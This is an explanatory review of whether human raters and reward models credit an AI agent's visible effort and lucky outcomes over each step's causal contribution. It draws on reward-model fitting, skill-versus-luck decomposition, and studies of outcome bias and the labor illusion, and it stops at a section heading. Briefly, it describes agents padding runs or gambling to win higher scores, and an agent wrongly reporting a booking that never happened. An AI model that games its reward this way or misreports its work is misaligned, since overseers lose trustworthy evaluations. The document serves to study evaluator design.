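# Do Human Raters and Reward Models Reward Visible Effort over Causal Contribution?

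## What is the difference between effort, outcome and contribution?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, reasoning, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and reading the results until it finishes or runs out of budget. To improve agents, developers need to tell good attempts from bad ones. A program can sometimes check the result, but developers often rely on an evaluator that reads the whole attempt and scores it, or picks the better of two attempts. The evaluator may be a person, a reward model (a model trained on earlier preference judgments to output a score) or an LLM judge (a language model prompted to do the scoring). These judgments determine how agents rank and, in training, which behaviour becomes more common.

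The effort that went into an attempt is easy to see, and the outcome usually is too. Each step's contribution, meaning how much it improved the odds of success, is much harder to see because the record shows only what happened, not what would have happened otherwise. If evaluators reward long records or lucky outcomes, training on their scores encourages agents to pad their work and gamble. Testing whether evaluators do this requires definitions of effort, outcome and contribution that are precise enough to measure.

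### Trajectories, and how raters compare them

Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines a trajectory as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning, intermediate results and any other interactions. It distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. For example, an agent may end with the message "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation. In *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge agents operating a computer through its screen, each step of the trajectory pairs a screenshot with the agent's thought and action.

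Visible effort is whatever makes such a record look laborious: its length, the number of steps, the retries, the citations, the time taken.

Much of current practice in collecting judgments follows a scheme that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled up in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017). They showed contractors two clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. Contractors chose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell", averaging three to five seconds per pair. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of absolute scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and they were just as useful for learning.

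The contractors' instructions were to select the clip in which "better things happen", and the Atari version added that they should not worry about how the agent had got into its situation. Contractors who followed these instructions would be judging events. Events closely reflect skill when a robot's whole job is to move to the right, but they may not in a forty-step research task with unreliable tools.

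With language agents, raters usually compare whole attempts. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such pairs, with trajectories of 2 to 64 turns. Both runs in a pair start from the same user request and the same tools, so only the agent's conduct differs. A rater could still answer many different questions about a pair, so recent designs specify which question to answer. The instructions in *PADMÉ* (2026), a project on testing evaluators of agents, name a single criterion and state that a conversation can fail the task and still be the better one on that criterion. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of efficiency, tells annotators that both runs succeeded and asks which one took fewer avoidable detours. The interface hides the counts of turns and tool calls, but it shows the background of the task because a call that looks unnecessary may have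 been a necessary check.

### From comparisons to a reward

To train an agent, developers have to turn a pile of comparisons into scores. The usual tool is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give every run a number r. The probability that a rater prefers run 1 to run 2 is then

P(run 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

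The reward model is a neural network that takes a run as input and outputs a score, r. Fitting it means adjusting the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model gave the preferred run a 73% chance, and 1.31 if it gave that run a 27% chance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a mathematical treatment of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the predictions depend only on these differences, adding ten points to every score changes none of them, and a raw score of 7 means nothing by itself.

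In reinforcement learning, the agent makes attempts, the reward model gives them its fitted scores, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers can also sample several attempts and keep the one with the top score (best-of-N), or skip the separate reward model and train the agent directly on the pairs. A reward model reduces the need for human feedback. Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1% of their agent's interactions with its environment. The reward for the rest depended on the model's extrapolation from the raters' judgments and quirks.

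*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the formula assumes that preferences are transitive, don't depend on who is annotating, and are determined by a single number per run, and that these assumptions often fail in practice. The last of these assumptions matters most here. If raters choose the longer of two equally useful runs 73% of the time, a reward model that fits those choices well must give the longer run about one extra point, and no one can tell from the score alone that the point is for length.

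### Splitting a result into contribution and chance

Whether the extra point is a mistake depends on what the additional steps did. The standard measure of this in reinforcement learning is the advantage of an action. For a task that either succeeds or fails, let V be the probability of success from a given stage if the agent continues as usual, and let Q be the probability of success once it has taken a particular step. Causal contribution here means the step's advantage, Q − V, which is how much the step changed the probability of success compared with what the agent would otherwise have done.

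*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) treats the advantage as the causal effect of an action on the result. It opens with two people who each buy a lottery ticket and pick their favourite numbers. One wins a million dollars. Picking those numbers did lead to the prize, but both picks had the same expected winnings, so the difference in their winnings is luck.

To separate luck from skill over many steps, Pan and Schölkopf imagine nature as a second player who moves after the agent. The agent calls a tool, and nature decides what the tool returns. That response shifts the probability of success again, from Q to some new value V′, and the shift V′ − Q is the chance term. Put the two moves together and Q drops out:

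(Q − V) + (V′ − Q) = V′ − V

So the contribution and the chance term of a step add up to the total change in the probability of success across it. Over a whole run the intermediate values cancel in the same way, since each step starts where the previous one ended. Only the two ends remain:

result − initial expectation = sum of contributions + sum of chance terms

Here the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Pan and Schölkopf prove a more general version, with rewards that arrive along the way and count for less the later they come. They assume that the agent observes the full state of its environment, but a language agent has only its own history. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identity to that case. Chance terms average zero over the environment's possible responses. Contributions average zero over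 the choices the agent usually makes, so the agent gets no credit for activity alone.

Take an agent with two tools for a job. Tool A succeeds 90% of the time and tool B 60%, and the agent picks each of them half the time, so before it chooses it can expect to succeed with probability 0.75. It picks B and succeeds. The choice contributed 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15. Chance contributed 1 − 0.60 = +0.40. Together they make +0.25, which is exactly the surplus of the result over the expectation. The other possible runs work out the same way:

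| Tool and result | How often | Contribution | Chance | Result minus 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, success | 45% | +0.15 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| A, failure | 5% | +0.15 | −0.90 | −0.75 |
| B, success | 30% | −0.15 | +0.40 | +0.25 |
| B, failure | 20% | −0.15 | −0.60 | −0.75 |

Success with A and success with B have the same surplus, so an evaluator who looks only at the result cannot tell the good pick from the bad one. If A fails and B succeeds, the same evaluator prefers B, the worse decision.

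Suppose that before calling tool B, the agent reads the same file three times, restates its plan, and searches for something it already knows. Suppose also that these five extra steps don't change its chance of success or its later choice between the tools. At each of them, Q and V are both 0.75, so the contribution is zero. The responses contain no new information, so the chance terms are zero too. The totals stay at −0.15 and +0.40, while the record grows from one step to six.

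A step with zero advantage can still matter, because the advantage compares the step with the agent's own habits. If this agent always used tool A, its initial expectation would be 0.90 and picking A would add nothing to it, even though picking B would have lowered it by 30 percentage points. Showing that a step is padding requires checking what happens when the agent skips it. A repeated test that could catch a mistake is not padding, even if it looks redundant. If steps are limited, a wasteful step may have a negative contribution, because it uses up steps the agent needs later.

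The example also assumes the probabilities are known. In real runs, someone has to estimate them, typically by restarting the agent many times from the same point. Anthropic's guide notes that an agent may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, so the company's engineers run several trials per task.

### Can preference labels carry this information?

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that most work on learning from comparisons assumes that people prefer whichever stretch of behaviour collected more reward. A rater of that kind can favour a bad decision with a lucky outcome, like buying a lottery ticket. Knox and colleagues propose regret as the alternative, meaning the shortfall of each action against the best one available. (In the two-tool example the regret of B is 0.30 and the regret of A is zero.)

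In their example, a safe action yields 0, and a risky action has equal odds of winning some amount or losing 10, so the risk is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10. A rater who judges outcomes without error ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, whether the win is 9 or 11. Even unlimited judgments of this kind therefore cannot reveal whether the agent should gamble. A rater who judges decisions ranks the risky action above the safe one when the win is 11 and below it when the win is 9, regardless of how the gamble turns out. The argument depends on error-free raters. If raters are less consistent on close calls, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, the frequency of their choices restores some of the missing information.

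It is unclear whether real people discount luck. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted human choices between clips better than collected reward did, in a game about a delivery vehicle on a grid. But the game involved no chance. Regret did better because it accounts for how promising the vehicle's position is when a clip ends, so the finding is no evidence that people discount luck.

A follow-up, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), added chance by putting tunnels on the grid that teleport the vehicle to a random exit. It also varied the wording of the question, with ten people per wording. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" did not shift choices significantly towards regret. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" did, although the researchers had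 designed that wording to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up. These groups are too small to support firm conclusions. Changing what raters saw on the screen had a larger effect. In an experiment without chance, displaying the regret of each path raised the share of choices that regret correctly predicts from 55.9% to 75.8%. Displaying the score raised the share that collected reward correctly predicts from 48.6% to 75.3%.

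### When length or success is fair evidence

Results can still help an evaluator judge a decision. If the evaluator cannot see which of the two tools the agent picked, the probability that it picked A starts at 50%, rises to 60% after a success, and falls to 20% after a failure. An evaluator who ignored the result would therefore judge the decision worse. But if the evaluator knows the choice and both success rates, the contribution of picking B is −0.15 whatever happens next, and giving the decision a higher mark after a success is an error.

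Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, made this distinction for human decisions. They separate what only the decision-maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. An outcome can be legitimate evidence of what only the decision-maker knew. If the judge already knows everything the decision-maker knew, any weight the judge gives the outcome is outcome bias. They tested for this bias by telling judges all the odds, such as an 8% risk of dying in a heart operation, and varying only whether the patient lived.

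Hershey and Baron argued in 1992 that research on judgment by outcomes had failed to establish that such judgment is a bias. Lipshitz replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995) that it can be studied without settling that question. The question is hard to set aside when training agents, because an evaluator that relies on results for lack of other information needs more information, whereas one that has the information and still relies on results needs correcting.

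Length works the same way. A rater with five minutes and no means of checking an agent's claims may reasonably take twenty consulted pages as a sign that the agent looked things up, provided that longer runs in that pool are right more often. An evaluator is biased if it gives length more weight than this correlation supports, given everything else it can see. The correlation is also specific to that pool of runs. An agent trained on a reward that favors length can learn to produce longer runs without the research behind them, so length may no longer be the fair cue it was for the original raters.

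### What would show that an evaluator rewards effort over contribution

People, reward models and LLM judges can each confuse effort, outcome and contribution for different reasons, so a finding about one may not hold for the others. People have limited time and attention. A reward model learns whatever patterns predict its training labels, including the raters' mistakes, and can make new errors on runs unlike those it was trained on. An LLM judge gets its criteria from a prompt, and a different prompt may change its biases.

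In practice, the evaluators also depend on one another. Wang and colleagues took their preference labels from panels of three LLM judges, and two people then audited 291 of the pairs. The two people's agreement with each other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for safety refusals. These figures do not measure how often the two people agreed with the panel.

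A correlation between length and score is weak evidence of bias, since the longer runs may simply be better. Experiments that change one thing at a time can do more:

- Insert steps that leave the probability of success unchanged, keep everything else, and see whether the score rises. The evaluator must have enough information to recognise the steps as idle.
- Keep the decisions and the available information fixed, and change only the result. This isolates the pull of a good ending.
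- Pair a laborious run whose steps contributed little with a short one whose steps contributed more, and count which the evaluator picks. Only this comparison sets effort directly against contribution, and the measure of contribution has to come from known odds or repeated runs, never from the evaluator under test.

Existing designs only partly separate effort, outcome and contribution. *RideWay* holds success constant, but its annotators know that they are looking for detours, so their answers can show whether people are able to spot wasted steps but not whether they would mark them down unprompted. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a method for training software agents, compares runs only with others that had the same outcome, fits Bradley–Terry scores within each group and uses the scores as reward. Differences in outcome therefore can't affect the comparison, but differences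 in effort still can. Wang and colleagues address effort more directly by stratifying their pairs by length and including rejected runs whose main fault is redundant calls. However, they define a good process by a written rubric, so disagreement with their labels shows only that an evaluator has departed from the rubric. Reruns would be needed to establish whether it has also misjudged contribution.

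## Do people judge decisions by how they turned out?

Since the 1980s, psychologists have run experiments that vary the outcome of a decision and hold everything else fixed. On average, people rate the same decision higher when it turns out well, and so do many who believe the outcome should not count.

### Five experiments from 1988

Baron and Hershey gave 20 undergraduates 15 short medical cases. One involved the heart operation mentioned earlier, which had an 8% risk of death. A 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain, and a bypass would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70. His physician decides to operate, and the man either lives or dies. The students rated the decision, judging the quality of the thinking behind it, from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) through 0 (both options equally good) to −3 (incorrect and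 inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, success raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. The effect reached 1.23 points in one choice between two equally good diagnostic tests, but disappeared when a physician ordered a worthless test for a foot infection. Every student saw both versions of each case, spaced well apart, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. Students rated the two versions equally in 46% of pairs, the success higher in 44%, and the failure higher in 9%.

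A real physician may know things that a case description leaves out, so Baron and Hershey also tested gambles. In one, a man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. They told students to assume that a fair roulette wheel decides the gamble and that the man knows nothing they don't. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble 7.5 when the man won and −6.5 when he lost. Across four such gambles, winning added 9.9 points. The gamble's result also affected ratings when the man turned it down. Students rated taking the safe $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

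In another experiment, 29 students predicted how competent each physician would be in future, on a scale from 0 to 100. The physician only made the decision, and hospital staff carried out the operation. Baron and Hershey kept only the ratings of students who said that outcomes should be irrelevant to their ratings. Success still raised both ratings slightly, adding 3.4 points to predicted competence and 2.9 points to the rating of the decision on the −30 to 30 scale.

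In one of the five studies, 111 students in Baron's class on thinking and decision making each imagined that another student would pick card gambles for both of them. They stated how much they would pay, or need to receive, to let that student make the next picks. A red card won each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown mix. Switching to the ordinary deck after losing on the mystery deck is sensible, because the black card suggests that the mystery deck is short of red ones. Switching after a win is a mistake, because the red card suggests that the mystery deck has more red cards than black. In these stories the second draw always had the same result as the first, so the student who chose well lost twice and the one who chose badly won twice. After the two wins, 13 people became more willing to let the other student choose and one became less willing.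 After the two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Hardly anyone defended judging decisions by their outcomes. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants in the first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight were confident they had ignored outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points. A few participants in later sessions thought outcomes should count, and one of them argued that a good result shows a physician "has good luck with his decisions".

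### A replication with 692 people

Other researchers have cited this finding more than a thousand times, but it rests on only twenty students. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 participants and registered their analysis in advance. Each participant saw only one version, in which either the physician or the patient decided and the operation either succeeded or failed, so nobody could remember and repeat an earlier answer. Before rating anything, participants had to correctly answer four questions about the case, including one about the death rate.

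| Who decided | Study | After success | After failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Physician | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Patient | Baron and Hershey | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Patient | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The new gaps are 1.10 standard deviations of the ratings for physicians and 0.77 for patients, both large by the standards of psychology. The 1988 figures are 0.53 and 0.21, but they come from repeated ratings by the same people, so they aren't directly comparable with the new ones. The gaps in raw points are easier to compare, and they also grew. Differences in design and participants may each explain some of that growth.

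Baron and Hershey's students mostly agreed that outcomes should not count, but the replication's online participants mostly thought they should. When asked whether to take the outcome into account, every group averaged above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). Perhaps most people openly endorse what decision analysts regard as an error, or perhaps they read "outcome" as the possible outcomes that a patient weighs beforehand, which should count.

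Aiyer and colleagues also asked participants how responsible the decision-maker was for the decision. They expected higher ratings after a failure, but ratings were higher after a success (6.01 out of 7, compared with 5.51). Differences in perceived responsibility did not explain the outcome bias. Participants who read about a success were more inclined to think that most people would choose the operation. In an exploratory analysis, that belief accounted for about 15% of the bias.

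Neither study had a group that rated the decision without learning the result, so neither can show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. *Moral Hindsight*, a study of moral dilemmas, included such a group. It reports that people who did not yet know whether an action would cause harm found it less permissible than people who knew it had caused none, and more permissible than people who knew it had caused harm. So, at least for moral judgments, good outcomes raise ratings and bad outcomes lower them.

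### Does the ending come to look predictable?

Someone who knows the odds may still mark a decision down for bad luck because of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. In experiments published in 1975, Fischhoff told people how a story had ended and asked what probability others, who did not know the ending, would have given it. Their guesses were too high. Similarly, someone who learns that a patient died in surgery may overestimate how likely death was, and so rate the surgeon's decision as reckless. The outcome could also change the rating directly, without changing anyone's estimate of the odds. Baron and Hershey stated the probabilities to isolate this direct effect.

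Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, looked for both effects in a real decision. About two weeks after the 2012 Games closed, they surveyed people in Britain and Germany, 282 of whom gave usable answers. Respondents used four-point scales to rate how well the Games had gone, how foreseeable that had been, and how good the 2005 decision to award them to London was. With foreseeability held constant, each extra point of perceived success was associated with a decision rating 0.60 points higher among the British and 0.57 points higher among the Germans. Foreseeability had a smaller association of its own with the decision rating. The indirect effect of success on the decision rating, through foreseeability, was 0.04 among the British and 0.03 among the Germans, too small to distinguish from zero. These results are correlational, and people fond of London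 could have rated both the Games and the choice of city generously.

Experiments that vary the outcome of a decision mostly find that people judge the decision by how it turned out. In *Does Hindsight Bias Mediate Outcome Bias?*, Quinn, Pezzo and colleagues reanalysed three datasets in which people rated a couple's decision to invest its life savings, a social worker's decision not to report a child's broken arm, and Canada's decision to pass a gun law. The outcome had a very large direct effect on ratings in all three. None of the outcome's effect in the investment study, and at most a small part in the other two, came through people's estimates of how likely the outcome had been.

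Studies of blame suggest the opposite. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people. When the outcome was harmful, participants thought harm had been more likely, which in turn raised their judgments of negligence and blame. Kneer and Machery (2018), in *No luck for moral luck*, also traced outcome effects on moral judgment to differences in perceived probability. The studies may disagree largely because they asked different questions. Negligence is a failure to guard against something foreseeable, so anyone who thinks a harm was foreseeable has a reason to find negligence. A rating of how good a decision was need not depend on foreseeability in the same way. People reading an agent's run usually aren't told the odds, so both effects could occur at once.

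Baron and Hershey suspected that attention also plays a part, because a death brings the risk of death to mind as an argument against operating. They asked students how important various considerations were, and checked whether the arguments in favour seemed more important after good outcomes. This happened for physicians' surgical decisions and for gambles that someone took, but not for patients' decisions, medical tests, or gambles that someone declined. Outcome bias appeared in all the cases where this effect was absent, so attention is at best part of the explanation.

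### Coaches and close games

Unlike a student judging an imaginary surgeon, a professional coach who misreads a result may lose the next game. Sport also provides thousands of decisions that barely succeeded or barely failed, which medicine rarely does.

Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, examined 5,661 games of American professional football. They measured a team's strategy by how often it passed the ball instead of running with it. When six points or fewer decided a game, the winner was only 1.8 percentage points more likely than the loser to win its next one, a difference they could not distinguish from chance. A narrow result therefore gives a coach little reason to keep or change a strategy, but coaches kept more of their strategy after narrow wins than after narrow losses. Teams that passed ten percentage points more than average in one game passed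 2.5 points more than average the following week if they had narrowly won, and 1.45 points more if they had narrowly lost. Coaches also changed the offensive strategy when the defence was to blame, and they reacted about as strongly to losses that bookmakers had expected as to unexpected ones.

Lefgren and colleagues describe such a coach with a small change to Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The coach has some odds that the current plan is the right one, and updates them on the score margin. That should be all, because the margin already includes the fact of winning. A biased coach counts the win again:

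new odds = old odds × evidence from the margin × b after a win, or ÷ b after a loss

Here b is 1 for an unbiased coach and larger for a biased one. Suppose a coach is 60% sure of the plan (odds of 1.5 to 1) and the margin is too thin to be evidence either way. With b = 2, a narrow win raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. A narrow loss cuts them to 0.75 to 1, or 43%, and the coach switches plans. A coach who started at 90% would keep the plan after either result, so the bias would not show in the coach's choices. The data fit that prediction too, since teams with strong records changed course less after a loss.

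The later version of *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, which the three economists published in *Management Science*, studied professional basketball. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price reported that in more than 20,000 NBA games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Teams that lost by one point and teams that won by one had nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because BYU's *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again* reports that coaches changed the line-up a quarter of the time after narrow wins and a third of the time after narrow losses, which would make a change about 33% more likely after a loss.

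Free throws give a purer test. Because these shots are unguarded, a coach can affect how many the opponents take but has almost no influence over the percentage they make. That percentage should therefore not affect the coach's choice of starters, but coaches were slightly more likely, by about half a percentage point, to change the starters for the next game if the opponents made 80% instead of 70%.

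Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, confirmed the NBA result and found the same pattern in the top women's league, college basketball and the National Football League. They also found that the bias weakened over time in some cases.

In association football, whether a shot that hits the frame of the goal goes in is largely a matter of luck. *Fooled by Performance Randomness* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) compared shots that went in off the frame with shots that bounced away. Page's article *Skill vs luck* in The Conversation reports 2,387 that went in and 10,679 that bounced away, matched so that the players had shot from within 45 centimetres of each other. Journalists gave the lucky scorers much higher ratings for the match, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next one. According to UTS (2019), Page's university, the average performance of the two groups did not differ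 significantly, and the advantage from scoring was larger for players who had yet to establish themselves.

The higher ratings alone may be reasonable, since a goal helps the team however it went in, and a journalist may be rating the player's contribution to the score. The extra playing time is harder to justify, because that decision should depend on how well the player is likely to perform in future. *Skin tone penalties* (2026) compared narrowly scored goals with near misses and found that scoring raised light-skinned players' ratings more than darker-skinned players' ratings for the same actions. People may therefore treat the same luck differently depending on the player's skin tone.

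### Could the outcome have been informative?

Results can be fair evidence about a decision, so the most important studies are those where the evaluator already knows everything the decision-maker knew.

The bias was larger for roulette gambles than for medical decisions, but it should have been smaller if students had marked physicians down because they suspected them of missing something. On the same −30 to 30 scale, success raised ratings of medical decisions by between 2.9 and 5 points and ratings of gambles by 9.9 points, although the students were different. In the card experiment, reasoning properly from the outcomes would have favoured the student who lost. Baron and Hershey admit that participants may not have believed that they knew everything relevant, even when told that they did, but disbelieving plain instructions for no good reason is still bad judgment.

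People judging their own decisions know what the decision-maker knew, which removes the problem of hidden knowledge. Lefgren and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Ratner and Herbst in which students chose between two investments, one with a clearly higher expected return. Most chose that one and then learned how it had turned out. When they chose again, 23% of those with bad results switched to the investment with the lower expected return, compared with 2% of those with good results.

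The ambiguity of "a good decision" is a harder problem. Blank and colleagues point out that the phrase can mean a good process of deciding, or the whole event including its result. Someone who says ordering the fish was a good decision because it was delicious isn't making a mistake. In their survey, answers about whether the process was fair, transparent and responsible grouped together, separately from answers about whether choosing London had been a good decision overall. Aiyer and colleagues asked people to evaluate the decision, so some of the large effect they found may reflect this broader meaning. The card experiment avoids the ambiguity because it asked people what they would pay to let someone else choose. The evidence on coaches avoids it too, because it concerns how much playing time they gave to lucky scorers.

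There is also a practical case for rewarding results. Szymanski (2026) notes in *Are footballers rewarded for luck?* that performance-related pay is optimal when an employer cannot observe workers' effort and workers would otherwise lack incentives to try, even though it rewards luck. This can justify a bonus scheme, but it does not make the size of a bonus a good measure of how well someone decided. A developer who asks raters which agent made better decisions wants a measure of decision quality.

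### What weakens the effect

Baron and Hershey's participants judged decisions by their outcomes even when they knew that outcomes were irrelevant. In the card experiment, people who had taken a course on decision making still showed this bias.

Seeing a good and a bad ending side by side might help people notice that the decision is the same. Baron and Hershey's students, who saw both endings, often gave matching cases equal ratings, though they were still biased on average. The effect of the outcome was larger when Aiyer and colleagues showed each person only one ending, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to the side-by-side format. In agent training, raters commonly compare two runs, but these usually differ in both the decisions and the result, so raters don't get even the hint that Baron and Hershey's matched cases provided.

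Directing attention to intentions has better support. Aiyer and colleagues cite 2016 work by Sezer and others in which making the decision-maker's intentions more salient before the evaluation reduced outcome bias. Baron and Hershey similarly recommend reviewing decisions that turn out badly from the decision-maker's point of view at the time. Quinn and colleagues warn against targeting the wrong cause of the bias. In their data, correcting people's sense of how likely the outcome had been would have left most of the bias in place.

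The surest way to keep the outcome from affecting a rating is to collect the rating before the evaluator learns the outcome. For an agent's run, that would mean scoring each step before revealing what the tool returned and how the attempt ended. However, raters would also lose any legitimate evidence the result provides. They would need some other way to judge the odds, which were given in the bypass case.

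Football analysts estimate the odds with a statistic called expected goals, which replaces each shot's result with an estimate of how often similar shots go in. A shot that players convert one time in ten counts as 0.1, whether or not it goes in. *Dealing with randomness in match outcomes* (2020) proposes using expected goals to evaluate clubs, whose managers and owners often rely on recent results that depend heavily on chance.

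## Do people give credit for visible effort?

Visible effort may sway people's judgments, as outcomes do. Psychologists have tested this by telling people that the same object was quick or slow to make. Other researchers have made websites display their work, delayed chatbots' answers, and shown people an AI's reasoning. Visible effort often raises ratings, but sometimes has no effect or lowers them.

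### Poems, paintings and armour

In *The Effort Heuristic*, Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) proposed that people use the effort behind an object as a sign of its quality. In their first experiment, everyone read the same poem. People who believed the poet had spent 18 hours on it rated it higher than people who believed it had taken 4 hours, and thought a poetry magazine would pay more for it.

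The second experiment used two paintings by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. The researchers told half the participants that *12 Lines* had taken 4 hours and *Big Abstract* 26, and told the other half the reverse. Participants preferred *12 Lines* when they thought it had taken longer, and tended to prefer *Big Abstract* when they thought it had taken longer. Self-described art experts relied on the stated times as much as novices did.

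In the third experiment, participants rated a piece of medieval armour more highly if they believed the blacksmith had worked on it for 110 hours instead of 15. The difference was larger when the picture they saw was blurry. People apparently rely on effort most when they can't judge the work directly, as is often the case for raters who have a long run to read.

Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They replicated the painting result but not the poem result. A revised poem experiment on another platform, Prolific, gave mixed results. The painting and poem results may differ because people who rated the paintings knew both working times, whereas people who rated the poem knew only one and had nothing to compare it with. If so, effort may matter more when raters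 compare two runs side by side.

Effort, like length, can be fair evidence of quality. According to the review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (2025), it is usually reliable, since a paper that took a long time to write and revise tends to be better, other things being equal. None of these experiments tested whether people gave effort more weight than it deserved.

### Beliefs about effort and talent

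A painter who takes a long time may be careful or may lack talent. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, suspected that whether people infer quality from effort depends on which of these ideas they have in mind. In one experiment, they exposed participants to the idea that good art takes effort or to the idea that it takes talent. In another, they varied only whether participants were asked first about the quality of the work or the artist's talent. In both, participants inferred high quality from high effort only when the experiment had brought to mind the belief that good art takes effort.

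*The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite effect in three experiments. Undergraduates rated the creativity of twenty drawings from an earlier test of everyday creativity, and gave lower ratings to drawings they believed had taken more effort. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people praise effort in professional work but hold it against amateurs, because the two kinds of work bring different beliefs about creativity to mind.

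A rater's response to a laborious run may depend on the question asked. Extra steps could look like struggling when raters are asked which agent is more capable, but like care when they are asked which agent did better work. This is a guess based on studies of art, which did not involve rating agents.

### Moral credit for effort that achieves nothing

Visible effort also affects how people judge the worker. *The Moralization of Effort* (Celniker, Gregory and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies with 5,502 people, covering paid work, personal fitness and charitable fundraising. Participants saw people who displayed effort as more moral, even when the extra effort did not improve the result.

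*Is it Worth the Hustle?* (2025) replicated one of these studies in Germany and Mexico and tested whether older people appreciate effort more than younger people do. Celniker's review of the replication describes the evidence that age makes no difference as moderate to strong. The review appears with Fillon (2025), *Are people who exert more effort in a task seen as more moral?*

A padding step is much like effort that doesn't improve the result, so these studies are the closest that research on people comes to showing credit for padding. But participants gave the credit to the worker's character, and the workers were human. Raters might not give software the same credit, or might not let it affect how they rate the work.

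### The labor illusion

People can rate software more highly when it appears to be working hard. For *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) built a copy of a popular travel website and had 266 people search it for the same trip. Everyone got the same flights at the same prices, but some got them instantly and the rest waited between 10 and 60 seconds. Half of those who waited saw only a progress bar, while the other half also saw a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found so far. Participants then rated the service on a seven-point scale that combined its quality, whether they would use it, what they would pay for it and whether other people would approve of it.

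Displaying the work raised the average rating from 4.96 to 5.36, and the display helped at every length of wait. Longer waits lowered ratings overall, and they didn't raise ratings even when the work was displayed. The display always showed the same number of sites and fares, spread over the whole wait, so the experiment separated the time taken from the amount of work shown.

In a second experiment, 118 people tried two competing sites, one instant and one slow, that returned identical flights. When the slow site displayed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, the figures were 42% and 23%.

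Buell and Norton tested whether the display mattered only because it told people how much work the site was doing. They showed some participants a list of about 100 sites, followed by a 30-second wait with a plain progress bar. On average, these participants estimated that the service had searched 53 sites, compared with 28 among people who watched the search, yet they rated the service lower (4.49 against 5.13). The feeling that the website had made an effort on their behalf predicted people's ratings, mainly through gratitude towards the company, but this is only a correlation between answers in the same survey.

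Much of the display's benefit came from making the wait less annoying. In the same experiment, the average rating was 4.76 with instant results, 3.82 after a wait with only a progress bar, and 5.13 after a wait with the display. Most of the display's gain over the progress bar therefore made up for the drop caused by the wait.

Buell and Norton then varied whether the site searched 3 or 36 other sites, keeping the search time at 30 seconds and the best flight the same. The display again raised ratings, from 4.46 to 4.89, but the number of sites had no detectable effect. The display's benefit appeared larger with 36 sites (about 0.7 points) than with 3 (about 0.2), and the sample of 116 participants was too small to rule out a real difference. All five experiments in *The Labor Illusion* used simulated travel or dating websites, so participants were not booking real trips.

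### The same answer, streamed or shown at once

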